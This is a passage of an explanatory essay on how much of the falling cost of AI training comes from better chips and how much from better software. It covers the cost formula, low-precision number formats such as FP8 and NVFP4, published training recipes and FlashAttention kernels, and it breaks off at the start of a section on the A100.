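# Separating hardware gains from software gains in measured AI training efficiency

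## What makes up the cost of a training run

Training sets an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure the error in its output and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Training a model to any fixed level of ability costs less every year because chips improve, engineers write code that uses the chips better, and researchers find methods and data that need less computation.

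The total price of a training run does not separate these three components. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts the cost of training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 at no less than $4.6 million in rented computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. To predict the next tenfold fall, a forecaster needs to know how much of this one came from chips. If most of it did, the next one probably has to wait for new chips, but if most of it came from better training methods, a research group might achieve the next one on machines it already has.

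### Counting the work and the speed

Training computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the 6 as 2 × 3. Each parameter requires 2 FLOP, a multiplication and an addition, in the forward pass, which produces a prediction, and about 4 more in the backward pass, which works out the corrections. Attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, adds a further term that grows with the length of the text. This term is often small. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts it at about 2% of the total in that model's main training phase. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters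 are counted.

Peak throughput is the maximum FLOP per second that a chip's maker says it can perform. For 16-bit arithmetic, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists 312 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) for NVIDIA's A100 chip and 989.4 for its successor, the H100. The Beam team used 2,250 for a version of the newer B300. Each figure applies to one number format, which sets how many bits store each number and how the chip uses them. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Fewer bits usually mean faster arithmetic and larger rounding errors.

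No training run keeps its chips at peak throughput. Chips sit idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips. Much of a chip's arithmetic capacity also goes unused when it is poorly matched to its kernels, the small programs that each run one operation, such as attention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that on a cluster of 512 chips, assigning machines to a job at random can slow it two- to threefold through network congestion. Utilisation, or MFU (model FLOPs utilisation), is the share of peak throughput that a run spends on the computation the model itself requires. A chip with a peak of 1,000 teraFLOP/s that does 400 teraFLOP/s of this computation has an MFU of 40%.

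MFU counts only the arithmetic that the model itself requires, but chips also do other arithmetic, mainly recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, known as activations. Storing all of them can take more memory than the chips have, so engineers often discard them and compute them again. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) puts the extra computing time at 30–40% when a run recomputes all of them. A second measure in the same paper, hardware FLOPs utilisation, counts every operation the chip performs, including recomputation.

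The paper's remedy was to spread more of the stored results across chips and to recompute only those that take a lot of memory to store and little arithmetic to reproduce. On a one-trillion-parameter model with 512 A100s, the time per training step fell from 94.42 to 71.49 seconds, and MFU ended at 56.3% with hardware utilisation at 57.0%. Since MFU is inversely proportional to step time, the slower version's MFU must have been about 43%. Its hardware utilisation was already about 57%, because recomputing everything adds a third to the arithmetic. Anyone tracking only hardware utilisation would therefore have missed a 32% rise in throughput.

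The "GPU utilization" figure on a monitoring screen is an even less precise measure. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that it can stay high while MFU drops when memory traffic, rather than arithmetic, limits speed.

### The cost identity

One more unit completes the set: a chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour, and it is what cloud companies rent out. The cost of a training run is then

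**cost = F × r / (U × P)**

where F is the FLOP needed to reach the target ability, r the price of a chip-hour, U the utilisation, and P the peak throughput of one chip in the format the run uses. U × P is the speed a chip delivers. Dividing F by that speed gives the chip time, and multiplying by r turns it into money. (With P in FLOP per second, a factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.)

The formula holds by definition, provided that U is averaged over all the chip-hours paid for. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, gives an MFU of 21% once training is running steadily, but 18% over all executed steps, because each restart begins with a slow warm-up. Training data that arrives late can cause further delays. The lower figure is better for a cost estimate, but even it may be too high if chips stood idle between steps.

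Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens of training text. F is 6 × 10¹¹ × 2.4 × 10¹², or 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip with a peak of 1,000 teraFLOP/s and a utilisation of 40% does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run takes a million chip-hours. At $2 each it costs $2 million. Some years later another team reaches the same ability for $200,000. In this invented case, every factor has moved:

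| Factor | Earlier run | Later run | Effect on cost | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (FLOP) | 1.44 × 10²⁴ | 0.36 × 10²⁴ | ÷ 4 | Algorithms and data |
| U | 40% | 50% | ÷ 1.25 | Systems optimisation |
| P (teraFLOP/s) | 1,000 | 2,500 | ÷ 2.5 | Chips |
| r (per chip-hour) | $2.00 | $2.50 | × 1.25 | Chips and the rental market |
| Chip-hours | 1,000,000 | 80,000 | | |
| Cost | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | ÷ 10 | |

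The new chips are 2.5 times as fast and cost 1.25 times as much to rent, so hardware price-performance (peak throughput per dollar, in a stated number format) has doubled. Software gains contributed a factor of 5. Of this, a factor of 1.25 came from systems optimisation, meaning code changes that run essentially the same training computation faster on given chips, and a factor of 4 came from algorithmic progress, meaning a fall in the FLOP needed to reach a given ability. Because the factors multiply, percentage shares only make sense on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, chips account for 30% of the fall in cost, which is the forecaster's answer.

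### Where the factors run together

That answer assumes that each cause moves its own letter and no other. For P and U the assumption often fails.

P depends on a number format that software has to make usable. A chip's data sheet can list an FP8 peak the day the chip ships, but a training run reaches that speed only after somebody has written FP8 kernels and found a training method that tolerates the rounding. Until then, the chip's working peak is its BF16 peak. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that specialised features such as lower-precision formats raised the price-performance of AI chips by up to an order of magnitude. They include advances that mix hardware and software in a combined measure of efficiency, which is safe but doesn't give forecasters separate rates for the two. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, use a hardware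 trend at 32-bit precision and note that the switch to lower-precision formats would make it faster. Analysts can therefore report different rates of hardware progress for the same chips, depending on how they treat number formats.

The choice of P also changes the reported U. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of training and serving systems, divides by a chip's BF16 peak, while *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy* divides by the peak for the format in use. If a chip has a peak of 1,000 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 2,000 in FP8, an FP8 run that delivers 600 has a utilisation of 60% by the first convention and 30% by the second. U × P is 600 in both cases, so the cost is the same. But under the first convention the gain from FP8 counts as better software, while under the second it counts as a better chip that the code uses poorly. An MFU figure is therefore almost useless for separating hardware gains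 from software gains without the peak used to calculate it.

U depends on how well the code fits the chip. The A100 tests of 2022 reached MFUs of 41.5% to 56.3%, or about 130 to 176 teraFLOP/s per chip. Beam reached 21% of a 2,250 teraFLOP/s peak, or about 470 teraFLOP/s. Between the two chips, peak throughput rose 7.2-fold, but delivered throughput rose only 2.7- to 3.6-fold. The models and clusters differ too much for this to be a fair test of the chips. Still, if we attribute the full 7.2-fold gain to hardware, the formula implies that software became two to three times worse, which seems implausible after four years of engineering.

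More likely, a new chip undoes part of the earlier optimisation work. Code that fits one chip generation well fits the next one badly, so engineers have to do more systems optimisation to restore utilisation. This is called re-optimisation. Some of the eventual gain requires both the new chip and the new code. That part is the interaction term, which has no symbol in the formula.

### What the common yardsticks include

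Published measurements of training efficiency come in several units, and each unit keeps some of the causes and drops others.

| Yardstick | In the formula | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP to a target | F | Algorithms and data | Chip speed, utilisation, all prices |
| Chip-hours | F / (U × P) | The above, plus chip speed, number format and utilisation | What a chip-hour costs |
| Time to train | F / (U × P × number of chips) | The above, plus the size of the cluster | What the cluster costs |
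| Dollars | F × r / (U × P) | All of the causes, plus scarcity and profit margins | Usually experiments and staff |
| Energy | F × power per chip / (U × P) | Algorithms, utilisation, the chip's energy efficiency, often cooling | Purchase price or rent |

FLOP to a target is the only one that isolates algorithmic progress, which is why Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose it. They found that between 2012 and 2019 the FLOP needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier, fell by a factor of 44. For a different and harder target, the level of a later classifier named ResNet-50, they measured a tenfold fall in FLOP, while entrants in a public contest had cut the dollar cost of that same target by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. By their account the dollar figure also takes in better chips, cheaper and more competitive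 cloud services, and higher utilisation. (The two measurements need not span the same years, so dividing 184 by 10 would not give the size of these other causes.)

Even F, the FLOP needed to reach the target, depends on which team trained the model and what settings it used. The original AlexNet run made 90 passes through its training images, but the model had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy by the 62nd. Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. For newer models, smoothing the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each correction, often changed measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final performance.

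Time to train is the most misleading measure of cost, because spending more on chips can shorten it without improving efficiency. In the 2022 tests, going from 280 to 2,240 chips on a 530-billion-parameter model allowed each step to process eight times as much text, while the step time rose only from 37.83 to 39.15 seconds. If the model learns as much per token from the larger steps, the run finishes almost eight times sooner but uses about 3% more chip-hours.

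The dollar cost of a training run depends on the accounting method. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $40 million to train, counting only energy and the run's share of hardware depreciation. Buying that hardware outright cost about $800 million. Both figures cover the final run alone. Cottier and colleagues estimate that all the computing used to develop a model, including failed attempts, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. For the four models they studied most closely, research staff accounted for 29–49% of total development cost and energy for only 2–6%. A fall in energy use is therefore a poor guide to a fall in cost, though it does affect how large a run a given power supply can support.

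### A chip's price and its performance

P is a physical property, so an H100 has the same peak today as when it left the factory, but the price of renting one has changed a great deal. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts H100 contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contracts hit a low of $1.70 in October 2025 and reached $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40% in five months. Demand had exceeded supply, memory prices had multiplied, and server makers had raised prices by more than their component costs had increased.

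The hourly rental price of the newer B300 changed more. It rose from $4.55 in late 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to figures from the start-up Liquid Compute reported in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). It then fell to $7.19 after new US export rules left Asian data centres with spare capacity. A team that repeated the same run on the same type of chip at the October price would have paid 70% more than a year earlier, and anyone who compared only the two bills would wrongly conclude that hardware or software had become less efficient.

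The price of a chip also includes the seller's profit margin. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, so the direct cost of what it sold was about a quarter of its revenue. If competition forced NVIDIA to sell at that cost, its chip prices would fall by roughly three quarters and hardware price-performance would quadruple, even though the chips had not changed.

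Developers that own their chips pay no rent, so the analyst has to estimate r. Cottier and colleagues depreciate the hardware by about 28% a year, the rate at which newer chips improve on price-performance, and charge the run for its share of the depreciation. Hardware worth $30,000 per chip would then cost about $1.10 per chip-hour, before energy. This is reasonable accounting, but it makes the rate of hardware progress an input to the cost, so anyone who infers hardware progress from such costs will partly recover the rate that was assumed.

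The choice of price matters more over short periods than long ones. Cloud prices give costs about twice as high on average as Cottier and colleagues' main method, but the estimated cost of the largest runs has grown at nearly the same rate since 2016 under both, 2.5-fold a year with cloud prices and 2.4-fold with the main method. Over a year or two, however, a 40% or 70% change in r can outweigh a typical year's improvement in chips. For short comparisons, it is safer to fix r for each chip at a reference price, or to report chip-hours and P and use dollars only when considering who can afford the run.

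### Why forecasters want the split

Forecasters often work with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the software gains relative to a base year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses the idea to express how a better method lets a developer do more with the same computing power. Separating the trends behind effective compute matters when one of them speeds up or slows down and the others do not. If they all continued unchanged, extrapolating their product would be enough.

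Gains from chips, systems optimisation and algorithms can speed up or slow down for different reasons. Chips depend on factories, and SemiAnalysis describes shortages of both advanced chip-making capacity and memory in 2026. Systems optimisation is limited because utilisation (U) cannot exceed 100%. Starting from Beam's 21%, the remaining gain on that chip and format is at most 4.8-fold, and from the 56% in the best A100 tests it is less than 1.8-fold. Algorithmic progress has no known ceiling, and its cycle is shorter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a better training method can go straight into the next run, and that AI systems may take over the intellectual work behind it relatively early. The rates of progress also seem to differ. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses annual gains of 1.37-fold for hardware and 3-fold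 for algorithms, taken from Epoch AI's published trends, though the second figure is very uncertain. A forecaster who expects automated research to speed up algorithmic progress, or a shortage to slow down chip progress, needs to know how much of the past gains came from each.

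## How new number formats on a chip become faster training

Much of the growth in peak throughput has come from chips that calculate with shorter numbers. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its magnitude and a mantissa that holds its significant digits. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, while BF16 has 8 and 7, so BF16 has a much wider range but less precision. FP8 comes in two layouts, E4M3 and E5M2, named after their exponent and mantissa bits. FP4 uses E2M1 and can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Developers have trained large models mostly in FP4, but doing so takes a good deal of extra software.

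### Why shorter numbers raise the peak

When a number takes half as many bits, the same memory and wiring deliver twice as many numbers per second. The circuits also shrink, because a multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gives an area of 7,700 square micrometres for a 32-bit floating-point multiplier and 1,640 for a 16-bit one on the same manufacturing process, a 4.7-fold reduction. Designers have usually only doubled throughput each time they halved the bits, because the supply of data only doubles.

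On NVIDIA's data-centre chips, BF16 arrived with the A100 in 2020, FP8 with the Hopper generation (the H100) in 2022, and FP4 with the Blackwell generation that followed. The table gives peak throughput per chip in teraFLOP/s:

| Chip | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 (FP16 only) | none | none |
| A100 | 312 | none | none |
| H100 | 989 | about 2,000 | none |
| Blackwell in GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
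| Blackwell in GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

The GB200's 16-bit figure comes from Patel and Nishball's *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (2024). NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists FP8 as twice as fast as BF16 on both Blackwell versions, and FP4 as four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300. The last row assumes that the GB300 has the same BF16 peak as the GB200.

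All of these are dense figures. Data sheets often list a number twice as high, which assumes structured sparsity, in which two of every four weights are zero and the chip skips them. Ordinary training does not keep half the weights at zero, so the dense figure is the right one for a training estimate. Dally's H100 slide gives both figures for FP8, 2,000 teraFLOP/s dense and 4,000 sparse. Dally's later talk *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) lists 20,000 teraFLOP/s for the B200 in FP4 without a label, but it almost certainly assumes sparsity because it is about twice the dense peak. Using the sparse peak by mistake halves the reported utilisation.

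Even among dense figures, the GB200's speed advantage over the H100 depends on the number format. The GB200 is 2.5 times as fast in BF16, 5 times as fast when each chip uses its shortest format, and 10 times as fast when its FP4 figure is compared with the H100's BF16 figure. Patel and Nishball point out that Blackwell also has twice Hopper's silicon area. For the air-cooled B200, which has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s, they calculate that throughput per unit of area rose by only 14%. Most of the improvement came from using more silicon and fewer bits per number.

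AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in these chips, supports a 4-bit format called MXFP4. An industry group standardised the format, and Blackwell chips can also run it. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, a collection of vendors' statements about a public speed contest, AMD reports a 3.5-fold gain on one fine-tuning test from its MI300X chip using an 8-bit format to its MI355X using MXFP4. The chip, format and software all changed together, so this figure can't show how much each contributed.

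### What software must do before training can use a format

Most numbers in a training run do not fit into FP4 as they are. Suppose an array of gradients, the values that determine how training adjusts each parameter, includes 0.030, 0.012, −0.004 and 0.0009. The smallest FP4 value above zero is 0.5, so all four round to zero and contribute nothing to learning.

The remedy is to divide the numbers by a scaling factor before rounding and to multiply by the same factor afterwards. Software usually picks the factor that maps the largest magnitude to 6, the top of the FP4 range. If the largest value in the whole array is 3.0, a single factor for the array is 0.5. The four gradients are still lost, because even 0.030 becomes only 0.06. A separate factor for each small block of neighbouring values works better. If 0.030 is the largest value in its block, the block's factor is 0.005:

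| Original value | One factor for the array (0.5) | One factor for the block (0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 0.06 → 0 | 6 → 6, restored as 0.030 |
| 0.012 | 0.024 → 0 | 2.4 → 2, restored as 0.010 |
| −0.004 | −0.008 → 0 | −0.8 → −1, restored as −0.005 |
| 0.0009 | 0.0018 → 0 | 0.18 → 0 |

Three of the four gradients survive, with errors of up to 25%.

NVFP4, NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, uses blocks of 16 values and stores each block's factor in FP8. FP8 also has a limited range, so NVFP4 first multiplies the block factors by a 32-bit factor for the whole array to bring them within that range. In the example, the array's factor is 6 × 448 / 3.0 = 896, where 448 is the largest E4M3 value. The block factor then becomes 0.005 × 896 = 4.48, which E4M3 stores as 4.5.

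MXFP4 is cruder because it uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as factors. When a block's largest value is slightly above 3, the ideal factor is slightly above 0.5, but the software rounds it up to 1, leaving the values 4 and 6 unused. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model in each format and compared their loss, the average error in predicting text. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match the loss that NVFP4 reached after 1 trillion. NVIDIA was testing its own format against the standard one, so an outside replication would be useful. If the result is right, two formats with identical peaks on the same chip differ by about a third in the FLOP needed to reach a target loss. This difference affects F in the cost formula, not P.

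The gradient of 0.0009 vanished even with block scaling, because its scaled value of 0.18 is closer to 0 than to 0.5. If this happens at every training step, small gradients never contribute to training. Stochastic rounding chooses between the two neighbouring values at random, with the closer one more likely. Here 0.18 becomes 0.5 with a probability of 36% and 0 with a probability of 64%, so the average is still 0.18. Individual errors get larger, but they no longer all have the same sign. NVIDIA found stochastic rounding essential for the gradients of a 12-billion-parameter model. In a smaller test, using it for weights or activations made training diverge, meaning that the loss rose and did not recover.

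One very large value can still push the rest of its block towards zero. NVIDIA's method therefore uses random Hadamard transforms, which add and subtract the values within each group of 16 to spread a large value over the whole group. The software transforms both inputs to the matrix multiplication so that the transforms cancel in the product. It does this only when computing weight gradients, where NVIDIA saw a benefit.

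Rounding also affects addition. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of thousands of small products, and if the running total has too few bits, rounding discards small additions. Engineers therefore keep the totals in a longer format, usually FP32, even when the inputs have 8 or 4 bits. They also keep the most sensitive parts of the model in BF16 or FP32 throughout. In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, these included attention, the master copy of the weights, and 16% of the linear layers (the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the arithmetic), mainly at the end of the network. When NVIDIA put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged.

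### DeepSeek's FP8 recipe

FP8 took some time to reach published models. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), NVIDIA's software library had supported FP8 training "for some time", but no open large model had used it before DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. By then Hopper chips had been on the market for about two years. (Developers that publish less may have started earlier.)

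The recipe in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had to work around two limits of the chip. Hopper's matrix units were designed for one scaling factor per array, but DeepSeek used one for every 128 activations and one for every 128 × 128 block of weights. DeepSeek also found that the H800, the Hopper version it used, kept only about 14 bits when adding up FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was almost 2%. DeepSeek's kernels therefore moved the partial sums out of the matrix units after every 128 products, applied the scaling factors and added the results in FP32 on the chip's general-purpose cores. This slows down the matrix units somewhat, but the H800 can run two such groups of operations at once, so one group multiplies while the other adds.

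Block shape also mattered. When DeepSeek scaled activation gradients in the same square blocks as the weights, a 16-billion-parameter model diverged in a run of about 300 billion tokens.

With the full recipe, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss for a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and a 230-billion-parameter model trained on about 0.9 trillion. DeepSeek considers this within normal random variation between runs. The comparison does not cover the final 671-billion-parameter model. The report describes the doubling of speed over BF16 as theoretical, so the actual speed benefit is less certain.

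*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a sceptical study of training stability, takes DeepSeek's custom kernels as evidence that earlier FP8 methods were not economically viable, since otherwise nobody would have needed to write new kernels. This doesn't quite follow, because DeepSeek might have wanted to improve on a method that was already viable. But the conclusion fits the two-year delay, and it suggests that much of Hopper's peak FP8 throughput was at first only theoretical for open developers.

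### NVIDIA's NVFP4 recipe

In its main test of the 4-bit recipe, NVIDIA trained the 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit (FP8) run. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model averaged lower on coding tests (56.67 against 59.52) and higher on multilingual tests (80.24 against 77.93). NVIDIA suspects that noise explains the lower coding score. If so, noise could also explain the higher multilingual score, and these benchmarks cannot detect a loss of quality smaller than two or three points.

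Whether a loss gap of 1.5% is small depends on how much extra training it would take to close. In the 8-billion-parameter comparison, NVFP4 ended about 1.5% behind BF16 and MXFP4 about 2.5% behind, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. At the same rate, closing NVFP4's 1.5-point gap with BF16 would take almost 60% more tokens, which would cancel most or all of a typical speed-up. This estimate is crude because it extends one measurement on one model.

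NVIDIA found a way to close the gap that takes less computation. Switching the 12-billion-parameter model from NVFP4 to BF16 for the last 18% of training reduced its loss to that of the FP8 run. Switching only the forward pass cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with about 6% of all computation done in BF16.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes NVIDIA's largest use of the recipe so far. The model has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Because a full BF16 run for comparison would have been very expensive, NVIDIA instead took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. On average, the NVFP4 run's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. This is weaker evidence than a separate BF16 run, because each copy started from weights produced by 4-bit training, and any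 lasting damage from that training would affect the copies and the NVFP4 run equally.

The run also diverged twice. NVIDIA traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to adding up gradients for the output layer in BF16 instead of FP32 to save time. The lower precision lost the small contributions from auxiliary parts of the model that predicted further tokens ahead. Going back to FP32 fixed the problem. The second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens, remains unexplained. Switching everything to BF16 didn't help, so FP4 arithmetic in those steps was probably not the direct cause, though earlier 4-bit training could still have contributed. NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate sooner than planned and cut the run short at 20 trillion tokens.

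### Evidence from outside NVIDIA

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of 4-bit recipes, but it is only partly independent, since its team includes researchers from NVIDIA as well as the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and the software company Red Hat. The team trained models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Their best recipe finished less than 1.2% behind BF16 on the smaller model and less than 0.81% behind on the larger one. It improved on NVIDIA's 2025 recipe by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points, respectively, without requiring new circuits.

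Short tests were also misleading. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and some of the weaker recipes looked best at the start. With every layer in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged, so a research group without the budget to train that long would have seen a success.

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, reports a gap to BF16 of 0.94% for NVIDIA's recipe and 0.59% for its own variant. The results across these studies are fairly consistent. Training in 4-bit gives a loss about 0.5–1.5% higher than BF16, and better software reduces the gap. There is no matched comparison from outside NVIDIA at the size and length of a frontier run.

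*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes an exception to the advice about sensitive layers. The 4-billion-parameter model trained for about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, without exempting the first or last layers, and then continued in BF16. Its unusual design normalises its internal values, which may make it more tolerant of rounding. The share of a model that can run in FP4 could therefore depend on the architecture as well as the chip.

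In the same project, NVFP4 made the whole training run only about 20% faster than BF16, even though the chip's FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak. We would expect this speedup if only 22% of the original training time had gone into work that became four times faster. Larger models should gain more because they spend more of their time on big matrix multiplications, but the ratio of two peaks is still a poor predictor of the speedup in a particular run.

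### Dally's division of a thousandfold gain

Dally's talks apply a similar breakdown to a much longer period. They chart what he calls single-chip inference performance (inference means running a trained model), from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100 and 20,000 trillion on the B200. He divides the gains as follows:

| Cause | Up to the H100 (2023 talk) | Up to the B200 (2024 talk) |
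|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Chip area | not listed | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Complex instructions reduce the overhead energy per operation. Fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, which Dally puts at 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers spreads that overhead over many more operations, so the overhead falls to 22% of the energy of the arithmetic.

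The chart shows peak rather than measured performance, and it compares different number formats. The K20X figure is for 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 figure for 8-bit and the B200 figure for 4-bit. The H100 and B200 figures also include a factor of 2 for sparsity. Without it, the gain from the K20X to the H100 is 500-fold.

The same thousandfold gain can also be split differently. The Next Platform, a trade publication, divides it into 4× for precision, 100× for architecture and 2.5× for the manufacturing process. The two versions are compatible if architecture includes complex instructions and sparsity (12.5 × 2 = 25) and a further factor of 4, which is the difference between Dally's 16× for number formats and The Next Platform's 4×. Going from 32 to 8 bits cuts the length of a number by a factor of 4 but the area of a multiplier by a factor of up to about 16. Whether the extra space counts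 as a benefit of the shorter format or of the design that used it is a matter of convention. On a logarithmic scale, number formats account for 40% of the gain in Dally's version and 20% in The Next Platform's. Dally also doesn't seem to apply the square rule consistently, since his step from 8 to 4 bits adds only a factor of 2, so his factors are best read as rules of thumb.

An unmodified program can benefit from a better manufacturing process, but the other factors up to the H100, which multiply to 400, help only if the program's code uses the new instructions, its calculations stay accurate enough in the shorter formats and its weights contain enough zeros. By that standard, 87% of the gain on a logarithmic scale required new software. The amount of work varied widely. For matrix instructions, most developers only had to update a library that NVIDIA had already rewritten, while FP8 and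 FP4 training required research, with trial runs of a trillion tokens or more. Shorter formats are easier to use for inference than for training because inference has no gradients to preserve, so Dally's factors probably overstate how quickly training benefited.

### Where to book the gain

Blackwell chips had FP4 circuits from launch, but the training gains arrived later. NVIDIA reports that its NVFP4 recipes made training up to 1.4 times as fast as with FP8 on the same GB200 systems in the previous MLPerf round. Some of the speedup may come from other software improvements between the rounds. Adoption was also uneven. Dell and Cisco still described using FP8 on NVIDIA chips, including Blackwell models, in their statements for the June 2026 round.

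One reason to credit the chip is that the recipe is useless without it. An H100 can store numbers in 4 bits, but as Patel and Nishball note, it has to convert them to 8 bits before calculating, so its arithmetic runs at FP8 speed. Blackwell buyers have also already paid for the FP4 circuits. Once NVIDIA adds a recipe to its free software library, anyone with the right chip can use it at little cost, so the gain spreads roughly as fast as the chips do. A natural explanation for why a typical user's training became cheaper is therefore that the user bought newer chips.

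The gain can just as easily be credited to software, because both rounds used the same chips. The standard way to measure software progress is to change the software while keeping the hardware fixed, and by that measure the whole 1.4-fold gain came from software. Without the research on scaling and rounding, the FP4 circuits would have gone unused during training. Agrusa and colleagues also showed that better recipes keep recovering lost quality on the same chips.

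Both arguments are correct, but they start from different baselines. The recipe has no effect on an H100, so if it is adopted before the new chip, the entire gain appears to come from hardware. If the new chip comes first, the recipe's 1.4-fold gain appears to come from software. Because this 1.4-fold gain requires both, it belongs to the interaction term, and analysts should list it separately or state which order they assume.

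The boundary between software and hardware also moves over time, as operations once done in code are built into later chips. DeepSeek's kernels applied scaling factors in software because Hopper's hardware could not do so for small blocks. DeepSeek asked chip makers to build this in, and Blackwell, which NVIDIA had already announced, does it in the matrix units.

In a forecast, the date assigned to a new format's gain matters as much as whether the gain is labeled hardware or software. An analyst who counts the gain as hardware progress when the chip launches will record it too early, by about two years in the case of FP8 in open models. Counting it as software progress when the training recipe appears risks extrapolating a trend that cannot continue on the same chips. On a GB200, peak FP4 throughput is twice peak FP8 throughput, so after a 1.4-fold gain from FP4, at most another 1.4-fold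 gain remains.

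## Why code has to be rewritten for each chip generation

New number formats are one reason new chips need new code. A more general reason is that chip makers improve the parts of a chip at different rates. From the A100 to the H100, for example, peak 16-bit throughput rose 3.2-fold, but main memory bandwidth rose only about 1.7-fold, from 2 to 3.35 terabytes per second. A program can run no faster than its bottleneck, the part of the chip that takes longest to finish its share of the work. Engineers tune code so that the other parts rarely have to wait. When a new chip speeds up one part and not another, code tuned to the old balance leaves some of the chip idle.

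Attention is the best-documented example. A matrix multiplication first gives each pair of tokens a score. Softmax then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. A second matrix multiplication uses the weights to combine information from different tokens. The two matrix multiplications make up almost all of the FLOP, but the exponentials run on separate, much slower circuits, and every step moves data.

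Tri Dao, a computer scientist at Princeton, and various co-authors have released four versions of an attention kernel called FlashAttention. All four calculate the same thing, apart from rounding:

| Version | Paper | Chip | Bottleneck it removed | Highest speed (teraFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 2022 | A100 | Main-memory traffic | 124 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | 2023 | A100 | Idle processors, slow non-matrix arithmetic | 230 | 50–73% |
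| FlashAttention-2 | – | H100 | – | about 350 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | 2024 | H100 | Matrix units waiting for data and softmax | 740 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | 2026 | B200 | Exponentials, on-chip memory traffic | 1,613 | up to 71% |

The last column is the share of peak 16-bit throughput achieved while the kernel runs. Unlike the MFU of a training run, it covers only attention and includes recomputation.

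### Two versions for the A100

An A100 has up to 80 gigabytes of main memory and about 20 megabytes of on-chip memory, which is roughly ten times as fast. The on-chip memory is spread over 108 small processors called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs.

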